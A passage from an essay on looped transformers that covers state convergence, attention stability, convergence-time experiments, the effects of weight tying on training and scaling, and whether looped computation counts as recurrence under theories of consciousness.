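Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, adds that a vector can change in length without changing in direction. He trained a small model that always ran each block twice, then ran each block up to six times. The vectors grew about 9% longer on every pass, so by the usual measure the state never settled. But their direction changed less and less, and the next layer responds only to direction because it first rescales its input to a standard length. A state may therefore seem to drift when it has almost stopped changing in ways that affect the layers. Growth in length is unlikely to explain the results for Ouro, which rescales its state at the end of every pass.

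Settling is not a sign of a good answer, either. While the direction in Kolokolov's model settled, its predictions became much worse.

### Why attention settles too

If the state entering a layer hardly changes between two passes, the layer's attention can hardly change either. To compute its attention scores, a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix that the parameters determine, and then by X again. If X differs only slightly from its value on the previous pass, every term in the difference between the two sets of scores contains that slight difference as a factor. The last step turns the scores into proportions and cannot magnify the difference. Blayney and colleagues express this as a limit on how much the attention pattern A can change:

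‖A(t) − A(t−1)‖ ≤ (Bκ/√d) × ‖X(t) − X(t−1)‖

The double bars denote the size of a matrix. B is the largest size that X reaches, κ is the size of the matrix that the parameters determine, and d is the number of dimensions each attention head uses to compare positions. If Bκ/√d is 5, changing the input by 0.01 changes the attention pattern by at most 0.05, and the pattern stays the same if the input doesn't change.

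The argument requires the parameters to have the same values on both passes. With different parameters, attention could change completely even if the state stayed the same, as it can between two layers of an ordinary network. Equal values are enough, so the limit also applies to separate layers with copied parameters.

The measurements agree with the formula. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026), a paper about saving memory in looped models, reports that states and attention patterns stabilised together in Huginn and four sizes of Parcae. Olszowiec and colleagues summarised where each attention head in the last looped layer attended, and found that heads kept their roles from pass to pass in all eight models. The amount the heads changed correlated with the amount the state changed, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.99.

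Blayney and colleagues compared attention patterns over eight passes and found that a layer's pattern was most like its own pattern on other passes. This was true even of Ouro, though its patterns diverged when it ran for much longer than the four passes it was trained on.

### Stages that repeat

Layers at different depths of an ordinary language model do different jobs. Roughly, early layers mix information between positions, middle layers build a representation of the text's content, and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. Researchers call these "stages of inference".

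Blayney and colleagues scored each layer on how widely it mixes information across positions. The score is 0 if every position draws information from only one position, and 1 if it draws equally from all the positions available to it. In Retrofitted Llama, each looped layer's score soon became almost constant from one pass to the next, so successive passes showed nearly the same pattern of scores across layers.

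They then compared the profile of a single pass, together with any opening and closing layers, with that of an ordinary network.

| Looped model | Ordinary network | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae | A Parcae model of the same size, trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

The highest figure is the least surprising, because Retrofitted Llama was made from Llama and kept its stages. Its block repeats only the middle stages, while its opening and closing layers handle the first and last. Parcae and Ouro developed their stages while training from scratch. Huginn's passes also resemble one another, so it too repeats a sequence of stages, but that sequence doesn't resemble an ordinary network's. Blayney and colleagues attribute the difference to how Huginn rescales its state at every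 layer.

The most telling example of a repeated stage is in Ouro, where each pass has to end in a usable answer. Blayney and colleagues tried to read answers to multiple-choice questions from the state after every layer. On later passes, accuracy fell in the early layers and recovered in the late ones. The block apparently takes the state out of a form that yields answers at the start of each of these passes and restores that form by the end. Ouro's state is still changing, so a settled state can't explain the similarity between passes.

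Ouro's training scored every pass, which could have led each one to behave like a complete network. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small models with four passes and scoring only the final output. Stages still appeared within each pass, although the models may be too small for us to infer much about larger ones.

Repeated stages show that similar things happen on each pass, but not that the same weights are responsible. For example, the developers of the larger Ouro made its 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the smaller model and training further. Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the block, on its own, has a profile like Llama's. One pass therefore goes through the stages twice, using two sets of layers that began as copies.

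### Similarity that comes for free

Zhang and colleagues point out a problem with using similarity between passes as evidence. Suppose a model makes eight passes and reaches a fixed point on the fifth. The last three passes all receive the same state, so their attention patterns will match, as will any estimates of how the block responds to small changes in its input. Removing the sixth pass also won't change the output. If the state is only approximately fixed, these results hold approximately, provided the block doesn't magnify small differences.

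These tests give no information about the first five passes, when the state was still changing. The toy block that halves its input and adds 3 approaches 6 gradually, halving the remaining distance on each pass, while a block that outputs 6 whatever it receives gets there in one pass. After enough passes, skipping one has almost no effect in either block, and the late passes are all alike in both.

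Zhang and colleagues showed that the problem arises in practice. They trained 64 small looped models on two tasks. One was to output, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, and the other was to add one to a binary number. The models also differed in whether they had input injection, how they represented position, how many passes they made and their random seed.

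All 64 models were perfect on sequences of the lengths they had trained on, but on longer sequences their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Even models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 10% to 95%. Such large differences suggest that the models had learned different procedures, or had learned the same one to very different standards. The similarity tests found nothing of the kind:

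- In the 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping a single pass never spoiled an answer.
- The block's response to small changes was similar from pass to pass in every model, with scores from 0.85 to 0.99.
- No measure of similarity between passes had more than a weak correlation with accuracy on longer sequences.

In all 64 models, the state changed by less than 1% per pass during the last third of the run, so these results are to be expected. The models may still have a step-by-step procedure that the tests could not detect.

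The same caution applies to much of the evidence from language models. Huginn settles, which may explain some of the near-perfect similarity that Wang and Reid measured between its passes. The attention patterns in Retrofitted Llama and Parcae are also weak evidence once the models' states have stopped changing. Similarity on early passes is stronger evidence, as is similarity in Ouro.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi et al., 2026) discusses saving memory by keeping only the attention data from the model's last pass and using it on every pass. This barely affects Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics, but Ouro's accuracy collapses. Ouro's passes therefore can't be interchangeable, however similar their attention patterns look.

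A lack of similarity can mislead too. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) describes a looped model that determined whether a count was odd or even by cycling through four states. Its state on one pass closely matched its state four passes later. Successive states differed, but the block may still have followed a single rule, "go to the next state in the cycle".

### Convergence time

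To capture the early passes, Zhang and colleagues read the model's answer at every position after every pass. For a sequence of length n, they defined the convergence time τ(n, i) as the first pass after which the answer at position i stays the same until the end of the run. They calculated it only for sequences that the model solved correctly.

The important measurement is how the longest convergence time grows with sequence length. If it stays constant, the model is using a shortcut or only refining an early answer. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the model may be combining neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds for 8 symbols and six for 64. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model is probably working through the sequence in order.

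To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues revealed the symbols to a model one per pass, which forced it to work in order. The longest convergence time grew by exactly one pass per symbol. They acknowledge that the measure records when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the block computed it.

They applied it to group word problems, the running-result task described earlier. Each symbol stands for an operation, and in one version the operations are the 24 ways of rearranging four items. As an example, take four cups in a row, labelled A, B, C and D, and a list of eight swaps. The table gives the correct answers and the convergence times in two idealised runs, one in which the model advances one position per pass and one in which it advances two.

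| Position | Swap | Correct row | Convergence time at 1 per pass | Convergence time at 2 per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First two cups | BACD | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Middle two | BCAD | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Last two | BCDA | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | First two | CBDA | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Middle two | CDBA | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | Last two | CDAB | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | First two | DCAB | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | Middle two | DACB | 8 | 4 |

After three passes, the slower model has the first three rows right. On its fourth pass, it applies the swap at position 4 to BCDA, which it produced on the previous pass, and gets CBDA.

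The trained models behaved much like this. Over an eightfold range, their speed matched the minimum that training required.

| Passes in training, for n symbols | Positions solved per pass |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

These are median speeds on the four-item task.

The steady advance also shows in a model's accuracy when it stops early. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on all 120 rearrangements of five items, with one pass per symbol. On sequences of 32 symbols, these models got 26% of positions right after 8 passes, 51% after 16, 78% after 24 and 99% after 32. Each figure is close to the fraction of the 32 passes completed.

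Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the model depends on this advancing stretch by corrupting the hidden state at one position partway through a run. Later positions that the model had already solved were unaffected, but the error spread to those it had not yet solved. The boundary between these two groups moved at the model's measured speed. Most of the effect on other positions passed through the attention in the block's first layer, so this one component seems mainly responsible for carrying results forward.

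The pattern has limits. On the odd-or-even task, models always advanced at least one to one and a half positions per pass, however many passes they had. Models that learned addition on a 60-hour clock stopped advancing steadily when they had few passes. Many models never learned the harder tasks, and only 8 of 22 models trained from scratch learned one with 60 operations.

### The clearest case of repetition

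Models that solve one position per pass are the clearest case of one operation applied repeatedly to its own output. Each pass combines the latest result with the next symbol to produce the result that the next pass uses. The task defines the operation, so researchers don't have to infer it from similarities between passes. The state also keeps changing as the model solves more positions, so a fixed point can't explain the regularity across passes.

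The block could still reach each new result in a slightly different way. A constant speed describes only the outcome of each pass, and two passes could produce the same outcome through different internal steps. The corruption experiments make this less likely, but they don't rule it out.

*Inside the Loop* found a less even advance in looped models that followed arrows through a 16-node graph. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect which nodes along the path the hidden state represented after each layer. A model with sixteen passes for an eight-step path advanced about one node per pass in two of three training runs and finished by the twelfth pass. A model with eight passes needed about two passes for the first step, then caught up by taking two steps in one pass. Models with four passes took several steps per pass.

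Those models did use their own intermediate results. When the researchers replaced the state partway through a run with the state from a run that began at a different node of the same graph, the model completed the other run's path. In two of the three training runs tested, this worked every time if the replacement came after the second pass or later. But when the new state came from a run on a different graph, only one model in five correctly followed its own graph's arrows from the new node. So the state probably isn't a simple record of the current node that any run can use.

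These examples don't show that looped transformers in general apply one operation per pass. Wu and colleagues found blocks that switched from advancing two nodes to advancing one as the hidden state changed. Language models show little sign of an advancing stretch. Huang and colleagues recorded when each position in Huginn settled and found only a weak correlation (0.14) between a position's place in the text and the number of passes it needed. Some later positions settled before earlier ones. This is perhaps unsurprising, because most text doesn't require the reader to carry a single result from each word to the next.

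The advancing stretch supports the claim that the passes are instances of one type of mechanism, at least in these small models, because both their parts and their activities match. Like other evidence from hidden states, this doesn't distinguish the loop from copied layers.

### Idle passes

If the slower model in the cup example made twelve passes, nothing would be left to solve in the last four. A pass can also be idle at some positions but not others. Position 1 has its final answer after the first pass, so the next seven passes change nothing there while the model works out the answers at other positions.

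Language models also finish some positions sooner than others. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small model with a varying number of passes, eight on average. Half the positions had settled by about the sixth pass, but a tenth were still changing at the eighth. Predictions tended to settle first at spaces and last at words that carry meaning. When Logan froze each position as soon as its output settled, the model matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94.

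A pass that doesn't alter the answer may still change the probabilities, so it isn't necessarily idle. In six of the eight models that Olszowiec and colleagues studied, the first pass settled the choice of word for 76% to 89% of the words the model wrote. But most of the change in the probabilities came afterward, as the model became more confident in that choice.

Training also affects how much later passes contribute. Kolokolov gave his models a learned gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales what an extra pass adds to the state. When training sometimes stopped after a single pass, the model had to do most of its computation in that pass, so the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5 and extra passes made only small corrections. The gates in most blocks stayed between about 0.6 and 0.9 when training always used at least two passes.

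The block can keep running without effect after the task is complete. Logan treats these as alternatives, asking whether the passes after convergence are "spinning without effect" or the computation is finished, and concludes from the shrinking changes that it is finished. That leaves open whether the mechanism still acts in those passes, but without effect, or does not act at all.

Machamer and colleagues define a mechanism as something that produces changes from start conditions to finish conditions. A pass that begins and ends in the same state can still fit this definition, because its layers may make changes that cancel out. In the toy block at its fixed point, layer A turns 6 into 3 and layer B turns 3 back into 6. The same is true of a trained model whose layers have settled at different fixed points. Each layer still changes the state, even though the pass as a whole does not.

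If two changes within a pass cancel out, skipping the pass gives the same output. A skip test therefore can't distinguish a mechanism that acts without net effect from one that doesn't act. Telling them apart requires looking inside the pass, or disturbing the state and seeing what the block does.

Zhang and colleagues replaced the stored result at positions the model had already solved, then let the run continue. In three of the four models they tested, the damage was almost total and permanent. In the fourth, the block restored the correct result within one pass, leaving almost no damage. That block was probably recomputing the solved results on every pass, so its later passes at those positions were not idle even when they changed nothing. The other three blocks seem only to have carried the stored results forward.

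Someone who counts these models' passes as actions of one mechanism could reasonably include the repairing block's late passes at a solved position. For the other three, it is more natural to say the mechanism has finished with that position, although the circuits still do the same arithmetic there.

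## What tying does in training, and repetition without tying

The loop and the copied layers give the same output for every input until training changes their weights. A single training step is enough to make the two networks differ.

### One training step

During training, a program compares the model's output with a target and expresses the error as a number, called the loss. It then calculates a gradient for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

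With w = 2, two passes through the toy block F(h) = wh + 1 turn an input of 1 into 7. Suppose the target is 6, the loss is half the squared error, the constant 1 stays fixed and the step size is 0.1. The output is too high by 1, so the loss gradient for each parameter equals the rate at which the output rises with that parameter.

The copied layers output w_2(w_1 + 1) + 1. This output rises with w_1 at a rate of w_2 = 2, and with w_2 at a rate of w_1 + 1 = 3. The loop uses w in both places, so it outputs w² + w + 1, which rises with w at a rate of 2w + 1 = 5. Each weight then falls by a tenth of its gradient.

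| | Loop | Copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gradients | 5 | 2 and 3 |
| Weights after the step | 1.5 | 1.8 and 1.7 |
| Output after the step | 4.75 | 5.76 |

The copies are no longer equal to each other, and neither matches the loop.

The loop's gradient is the sum of the other two. This holds for any block and any number of passes: a tied parameter receives the sum of the gradients from all its uses. If L is the loss and θ_t is the parameter as used on pass t, then

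dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ_1 + ∂L/∂θ_2 + … + ∂L/∂θ_T,

where every θ_t has the value θ.

*DeepLoop* points out that each pass also uses the updated value, so the sum affects the output through every pass. In the toy loop, lowering w by 0.5 should lower the output by about 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The smaller changes to the copies should lower it by about 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3. The loop therefore overshoots the target and ends up further away than before, while the copies land close to it. In a real block, the gradients from different passes may partly cancel. *DeepLoop* scales down what each layer adds to the hidden state to allow for the worst case, in which the gradients all point the same way. This scaling improved the predictions of every model that ran its block more than once, and made almost no difference to models that ran it once.

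*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* divides a training example's influence on the shared block into a contribution from each pass. But every pass uses the resulting weights, whichever pass contributed most.

To save computation, the developers of several looped models, including Huginn, calculated gradients through only the last few passes, which leaves the earlier passes' terms out of the sum. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, studied this shortcut in nearly 600 training runs and found that, for the same computation, it was better to run fewer passes and train through all of them. If the toy loop trains only through its second pass, its gradient is 3 and w becomes 1.7 on both passes, even though the first pass contributed nothing to the gradient. In the copied layers, the same shortcut would change w_2 to 1.7 and leave w_1 at 2.

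Xiong and colleagues also compared looped language models with untied counterparts that had a separate copy of the block for each pass. When the copies were set equal, an untied model reproduced the looped model's predictions exactly. After training, looped models were slightly worse than untied models of the same width, by about 0.009 to 0.017 nats (a unit of prediction error), so letting the copies differ had helped a little.

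### From one parameter set to twelve

Tying seems to help on some tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that each applied twelve layers, with between one and twelve parameter sets. A network with three sets used them in the order ABCABCABCABC. One version of their running-result task, called A5, used the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce.

They trained the series in two ways. In one, all the layers had the same width, so networks with more sets had more parameters. In the other, they narrowed the layers to keep the total number of parameters about the same. The table gives average accuracy on sequences of 64 symbols, twice the length of the longest training sequences.

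| Parameter sets | Uses of each set | Same width | Same number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 23% | 15% |
| 3 | 4 | 17% | 5% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 23% | 5% |
| 12 | 1 | 15% | 5% |

With the number of parameters held fixed, configurations with one or two sets of weights learned the task, and every configuration with three or more failed. Zhang and colleagues report nine failures in nine runs, although their table shows twelve runs, three for each of four such configurations. They conclude that reusing weights was necessary for learning this task.

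That conclusion seems too strong, because the networks with three or more sets did not fail when their layers were as wide as the others', and they even did better than the fully tied network. The narrower layers probably caused the failures at least in part. Tying may have helped mainly by allowing wide layers with a small number of parameters.

The series also doesn't cleanly separate networks with repetition from those without, because only the last row has none. A network with three sets is a loop with a three-layer block and four passes, and it failed too.

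Zhang and colleagues also claim that tying changes which procedure a model learns. They cite earlier work in which ordinary transformers learned to combine symbols in parallel on such tasks, whereas their own looped models steadily extended a solved stretch along the sequence. If they are right, tying affects the type of mechanism a model learns as well as how many times the model uses it. The accuracy figures can't confirm this because they don't show how the untied networks worked.

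### How much an extra pass is worth

For language models, researchers have measured the cost of tying more precisely. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all applied 20 layers to each piece of text. Two opening and two closing layers ran once, and the 16 applications in between came from 16 separate layers, 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. They fitted the loss with the formula

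L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β).

N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the looped block, r is the number of passes and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The important one is φ, the recurrence exponent. If φ were 1, a block that ran four times would be equivalent to four separate blocks. If it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing.

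The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, a block that runs four times is equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. In an example from Schwethelm and colleagues, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

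The exponent of 0.46 depends on how the model is built and trained, and Schwethelm and colleagues stress on their project page that it is not a fundamental property of looped architectures. Calculating gradients through only the later passes lowered it to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry parallel versions of the hidden state between passes and mix them, raised it to 0.65.

The formula may also need to change for larger numbers of passes. Xiong and colleagues found that the gain from adding passes levels off, whereas in r^φ the value of a block keeps growing. Their formula predicted the results for held-out loop counts more accurately. Under it, with full training, two passes are worth about 1.9 blocks, four are worth 2.5 and eight are worth 2.8, and no number of passes is worth much more than three.

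The exponent φ measures what a model loses when its passes have to use equal weights. It doesn't show whether those weights belong to one set, so it can't be read as a scale from a single mechanism at 0 to separate ones at 1. Four copied layers that stayed equal throughout training would make the same predictions as the loop, so they would also be worth 1.9 ordinary blocks, although there are four of them.

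### When stored facts become readable

Tying can also affect when a model retrieves what it has learned. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on invented biographies of up to 100,000 people. It then fitted simple decoders to read facts, such as a person's birth city, from the hidden state at different depths. The looped models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times, and the untied models had 44 or 88 separate layers.

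| Network | Share of depth needed to reach half the final score |
|---|---|
| Looped | 23% to 65% |
| Untied, same width | 81% to 88% |
| Untied, narrowed to have about as many parameters as the looped model | 93% to 99% |

The final scores were nearly the same in all but one of the narrowed networks, so the main difference was in timing. Each untied configuration had only one training run, but the gap is large and appears at both depths. A possible explanation is that an untied network can leave retrieval to its last few layers, while a looped block uses the same weights on every pass and so cannot reserve its retrieval weights for the last one.

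Even so, tying does not determine how early the facts become readable. The looped models in the table were trained only on their final output. When Massoli and colleagues instead scored every pass and gave each its own readout, the facts became almost fully readable after the first pass in all eight configurations they tried.

Passes with equal weights can also contribute differently. *Loop-μP* (2026) compares what successive passes add to the hidden state. In trained four-pass models, neighbouring passes among the first three made additions that pointed in similar directions (cosine similarities of 0.60 to 0.70). The last pass's addition had little in common with the others and sometimes pointed partly the opposite way. In untied networks, a layer's addition mostly resembled those of nearby layers.

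All these comparisons are with ordinary untied networks, whose weights differ. Copying a trained looped block into separate layers would produce the same early retrieval and the same unusual last pass. Tying during training helps explain why the weights have their values, but separate layers can have those values too.

### Untied layers that act alike

Untied layers can still resemble one another. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied "depth-grown" models, which start with few layers. At intervals during training, the developers duplicate layers in the middle. Every layer, including each duplicate, has its own weights throughout. The toy copies similarly began at 2 and moved to 1.8 and 1.7.

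The grown models worked in some of the same ways as looped ones. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the contribution of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, matching the size of the block that the developers had duplicated or looped. In each group of four layers, one layer drew directly on most of the layers before it.

Kapl and colleagues then repeated four of the middle layers in grown models after training. On a task that involved copying words, this as much as doubled accuracy, although the models hadn't been trained to loop. The first repeat gave most of the gain, two repeats usually gave the best result, and further repeats often made it worse. An ordinary model of the same size rarely benefited.

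The growing procedure suggests a reason. Just after duplication, the copy of a layer or block receives the original's output, so the weights have to process something close to their own output. Later training may preserve some of their ability to do this. If so, the extra repeat gives the block input similar to what it processed earlier in training.

Neighbouring blocks in a grown model are similar but have separate parameters. Running one of them twice creates a short loop, in which the same parameters are applied to their own output. A block can therefore be usefully repeated without tying during training. The limit of about two repeats also shows that a block that can use its own output once may not be able to do so many times.

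*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports modest but consistent gains from repeating a range of layers in ordinary language models with frozen weights, so duplication isn't always necessary. Its method blends the states from successive repeats to keep them stable, which may be why it worked when simple repetition in Kapl and colleagues' ordinary model mostly did not.

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that consecutive layers in image-processing networks fall into a few groups with similar hidden states. The researchers trained looped substitutes for DINOv2, an image model with untied layers. A substitute with two looped blocks kept 96% of DINOv2's accuracy at classifying images, and one with three kept 98%. Repeated blocks can therefore do nearly the same job as the original layers. The result is weaker evidence that the original layers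 all perform one operation, because the substitutes could reach similar results in a different way.

How similar two layers seem also depends on how they are compared. Wang and Reid measured each looped pass from its own starting point and found that the passes respond to small changes in similar ways. When they measured effects on the final output, the similarity between uses of the same stored layer was 0.676, no higher than the 0.711 average for all pairs of layers. For the final output, a layer's position mattered more than which weights it used.

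### Shared history and guaranteed equality

The blocks of a grown model are alike partly because they come from the same layers. This common origin explains why they are of roughly the same type, but it doesn't make them one mechanism, just as identical twins develop from one embryo but have separate hearts. Each block has been updated by its own gradients since they separated, so if being of the same type requires exactly equal weights, they are no longer of the same type.

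A loop's passes have a common origin, and their weights also stay equal however much further training they get. Perhaps this guarantee is what makes them one mechanism.

But separate weights can also be guaranteed to stay equal. *Speeding up Deep Model Training by Sharing Weights and Then Unsharing* (2021) describes a method that starts all the layers with equal weights and updates each one using the average of their gradients. In the toy example, the average is 2.5, so both copies become 1.75 and remain equal. Using the sum instead would take both to 1.5, as in the loop. At a chosen step, the method begins updating each layer with its own gradient.

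Suppose two engineers train identical networks in this way. One plans to let the layers diverge after step 1,000, and the other plans to keep them equal throughout. At step 999, the two networks store the same weights in the same arrangement and compute the same hidden states for any text. If guaranteed equality made the layers one mechanism, the second network would contain one mechanism and the first would contain several, only because the engineers have different plans. It seems better to say that both networks have several layers and that the second engineer's rule will keep them of one type.

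This might seem to conflict with the earlier suggestion that replicas of a tied block, which DeepSpeed keeps synchronized across chips, could form one scattered object. The layers in the 2021 method also change together until they separate. Someone who accepts scattered objects could say that these layers start as one parameter set and later split.

Counting synchronized replicas as one parameter set would be reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the passes share a working part. If one chip handles the first pass and another handles the second, each reads only its own replica. Synchronization keeps the replicas identical, but neither is used in both passes. When a chip reads a block from the same place in memory on every pass, the passes use the same stored weights, whether or not replicas are counted as one.

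### Frozen models

Most people use a looped model only after training, when its weights no longer change. Training would have made the loop and the copied layers differ, but this may seem irrelevant to what the model does now.

But how something would respond to a change can depend on how it is built now. Two lamps on one switch are wired differently from two lamps on separate switches, even though they look the same until someone uses a switch. Similarly, if a machine stores a frozen loop's weights once, a memory fault or an edit will affect every pass, whereas in the copied layers it will affect only one. Frozen weights may also be trained again later, as when Wu and colleagues trained the released Ouro model further before their experiments.

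The objection is still right that training is not part of any pass, so it can't be what makes the passes the work of one mechanism. Training the model again can show whether the passes depend on the same weights, but they already do or don't before that training begins.

Suppose a program loads a frozen network of eight copied blocks, detects that their values match, and stores them only once to save memory. The model's definition still has eight parameter sets, but the chip now reads one stored block eight times, as it would for the loop. If the mechanism is the physical thing that performs the computation, the copied blocks now run on one mechanism that acts repeatedly. The program would have to make the copies again before anyone could train the eight blocks separately.

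## What must persist for processing to count as recurrent

Some neuroscientists think that conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, in which signals return to parts of the brain that have already processed them. Anyone who applies this idea to an AI system has to decide what a signal must return to. Copied layers count as recurrent if the signal only has to go through the same kind of step again, but not if it must return to the same physical thing. This choice resembles the one between counting mechanisms as types and as tokens.

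### Two kinds of recurrence

Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They derive fourteen "indicator properties" from several scientific theories. These are features that make an AI system a better candidate for subjective experience. The first comes from recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed to explain conscious vision. According to Lamme, a first sweep of activity through the brain's visual areas picks out features of a scene without producing experience. Experience begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones, which helps organise the features into objects against a background.

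Such feedback loops allow a neuron to receive input that its own earlier output has influenced. Butlin and colleagues use "implementational recurrence" for networks in which individual physical neurons process information repeatedly like this. They point out that a network without feedback can mimic any finite run of a network with feedback, provided it has enough layers and the layers share weights so that they perform the same operations. They say that such a network has only "algorithmic recurrence".

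Butlin and colleagues chose algorithmic recurrence as their indicator, largely because hardly any current system could meet an implementational one, which would make it of little use for assessing them. To build a system with implementational recurrence, engineers would have to give each artificial neuron its own piece of hardware, whereas standard methods simulate all the neurons on general-purpose chips. Lamme also told them that his theory can be read as requiring only algorithmic recurrence. But they describe both kinds as possible indicators and don't argue that implementational recurrence is irrelevant to consciousness.

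They accept that algorithmic recurrence is a weak condition that many systems already met in 2023. They think a system without it is a much worse candidate for consciousness, but that having it may not make consciousness much more likely on its own.

Butlin and colleagues' second reason for including recurrence is that people perceive change over time, such as a bird flying from one perch to another. To represent such a change, a system has to retain information about the past and use it in the present. This is a good reason to require memory, but a weaker one to require shared weights. An ordinary untied transformer has different weights in each layer, yet attention in every layer draws on information retained from earlier in the text. A looped transformer can make all eight passes before it receives anything new, so its earlier passes are not a record of earlier moments in the world.

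### Equal weights and physical neurons

"Shared weights" could mean one tied parameter set or several sets with equal values. Equal values are enough for mimicry, as the copied layers show. If only tied parameters counted, two networks could perform the same calculations in the same order but differ in an algorithmic property, which would be odd. It is more reasonable to call the copied layers algorithmically recurrent too. On this view, algorithmic recurrence means that the same type of operation occurs several times in a row, whatever performs it.

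Shared weights are an imperfect test of algorithmic recurrence. In the graph-following models, one block performed different operations on different passes. And if the weights must be exactly equal, copied layers stop being algorithmically recurrent after a single training step. A looser test would need a threshold for how much the weights can differ.

Implementational recurrence requires the same neuron to act more than once, so it concerns object tokens. Suppose engineers built both networks in hardware, with one physical unit for each artificial neuron. In the loop, wires would run from the last layer of the block back to the first, and each unit would act eight times over eight passes. The copied layers would need eight sets of units, and each unit would act only once, so only the loop would be implementationally recurrent.

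The distinction is harder to apply on an ordinary chip, where no component is dedicated to a particular neuron and the same arithmetic circuits can serve every layer. If reusing circuits were enough for implementational recurrence, an ordinary untied network would qualify, as would almost any other program. If each neuron needs its own component, neither the looped transformer nor the copied layers qualify. The looped transformer does have a stored set of weights that the chip can read on every pass, which is more than algorithmic recurrence requires but less than implementational recurrence does.

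### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) contends that no experiment could support a theory on which consciousness requires physical feedback. Its targets are "causal structure theories", which make consciousness depend on how a system's parts interact. One target is recurrent processing theory, which the paper takes to require real feedback loops. The other is integrated information theory (IIT), on which a system is conscious only if φ, a quantity calculated from its causal structure, is above zero. In a feedforward system, where signals never return, φ is always zero.

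The argument starts from how researchers test such theories. They give people an input, such as an arrow flashed on a screen, and record an output, such as whether people say they saw it. For any recurrent network, some feedforward network has the same input–output function, so it would give the same answers in every experiment of this kind. Doerig and colleagues argue that researchers can't use measurements of brain activity to decide between the two, because they are still trying to find out which brain activity goes with consciousness.

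Causal structure theorists must therefore either accept that the feedforward network could be conscious, which makes their theory false, or deny it without any possible experimental support, which puts the theory outside science.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that this reasoning would exclude too many theories. Their example is Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary robot that behaves like a person by looking up every response in an enormous table. Functionalists, who identify mental states by their roles in a system's processing, can say that Blockhead lacks a mind because it processes information in the wrong way. But if matching behaviour made differences in causal structure untestable, it would make differences in information processing untestable too. Usher and colleagues would instead test theories on humans first and allow evidence from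 the brain and from first-person experience.

Three of the unfolding argument's four original proponents answered their critics in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022). They argue that IIT separates consciousness from everything measurable, which leaves consciousness with no causal power. People's reports of their experiences would then be untrustworthy, although IIT takes those experiences as its starting point.

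The unfolding argument requires only that the feedforward network produce the same outputs as the recurrent one, and it could work quite differently inside. The loop and the copied layers match more closely because they also have the same hidden states. In the dedicated hardware described above, a recording of where the activity happened would still distinguish them, because the same units would become active eight times in the loop.

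Some physical differences also appear only when someone interferes with the system. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* objects that an unrolled network matches the original only from the same starting conditions, and that the two tend to diverge after an intervention. Editing one stored weight does make the loop and the copied layers diverge, as it did with the toy block. But if a researcher makes the same change to the hidden state after the third pass in both networks, they continue in the same way.

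The unfolding argument therefore concerns whether the repetition matters to consciousness, not whether something in the loop works repeatedly. Editing a weight can test the latter without anyone having to report an experience.

The looped and unfolded networks also don't differ in timing. *Time consciousness* points out that unfolding adds layers in space but doesn't change the timing of input and output. Eight copied blocks must run one after another, just as eight passes through a loop do.

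### A machine with two registers

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a very small machine to show what an input–output comparison leaves out. The machine has two registers, x and y, each of which holds a 0 or a 1. On every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and updates both registers at once:

x' = y

y' = x XOR u

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is whatever x holds.

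Suppose both registers start at 0 and the input is 1 on every step. On step 1, x takes y's old value, 0, and y becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1. On step 2, x becomes 1, and y becomes 0 XOR 1 = 1 again, because x was still 0 when the step began. On step 3, x stays at 1, and y becomes 1 XOR 1 = 0.

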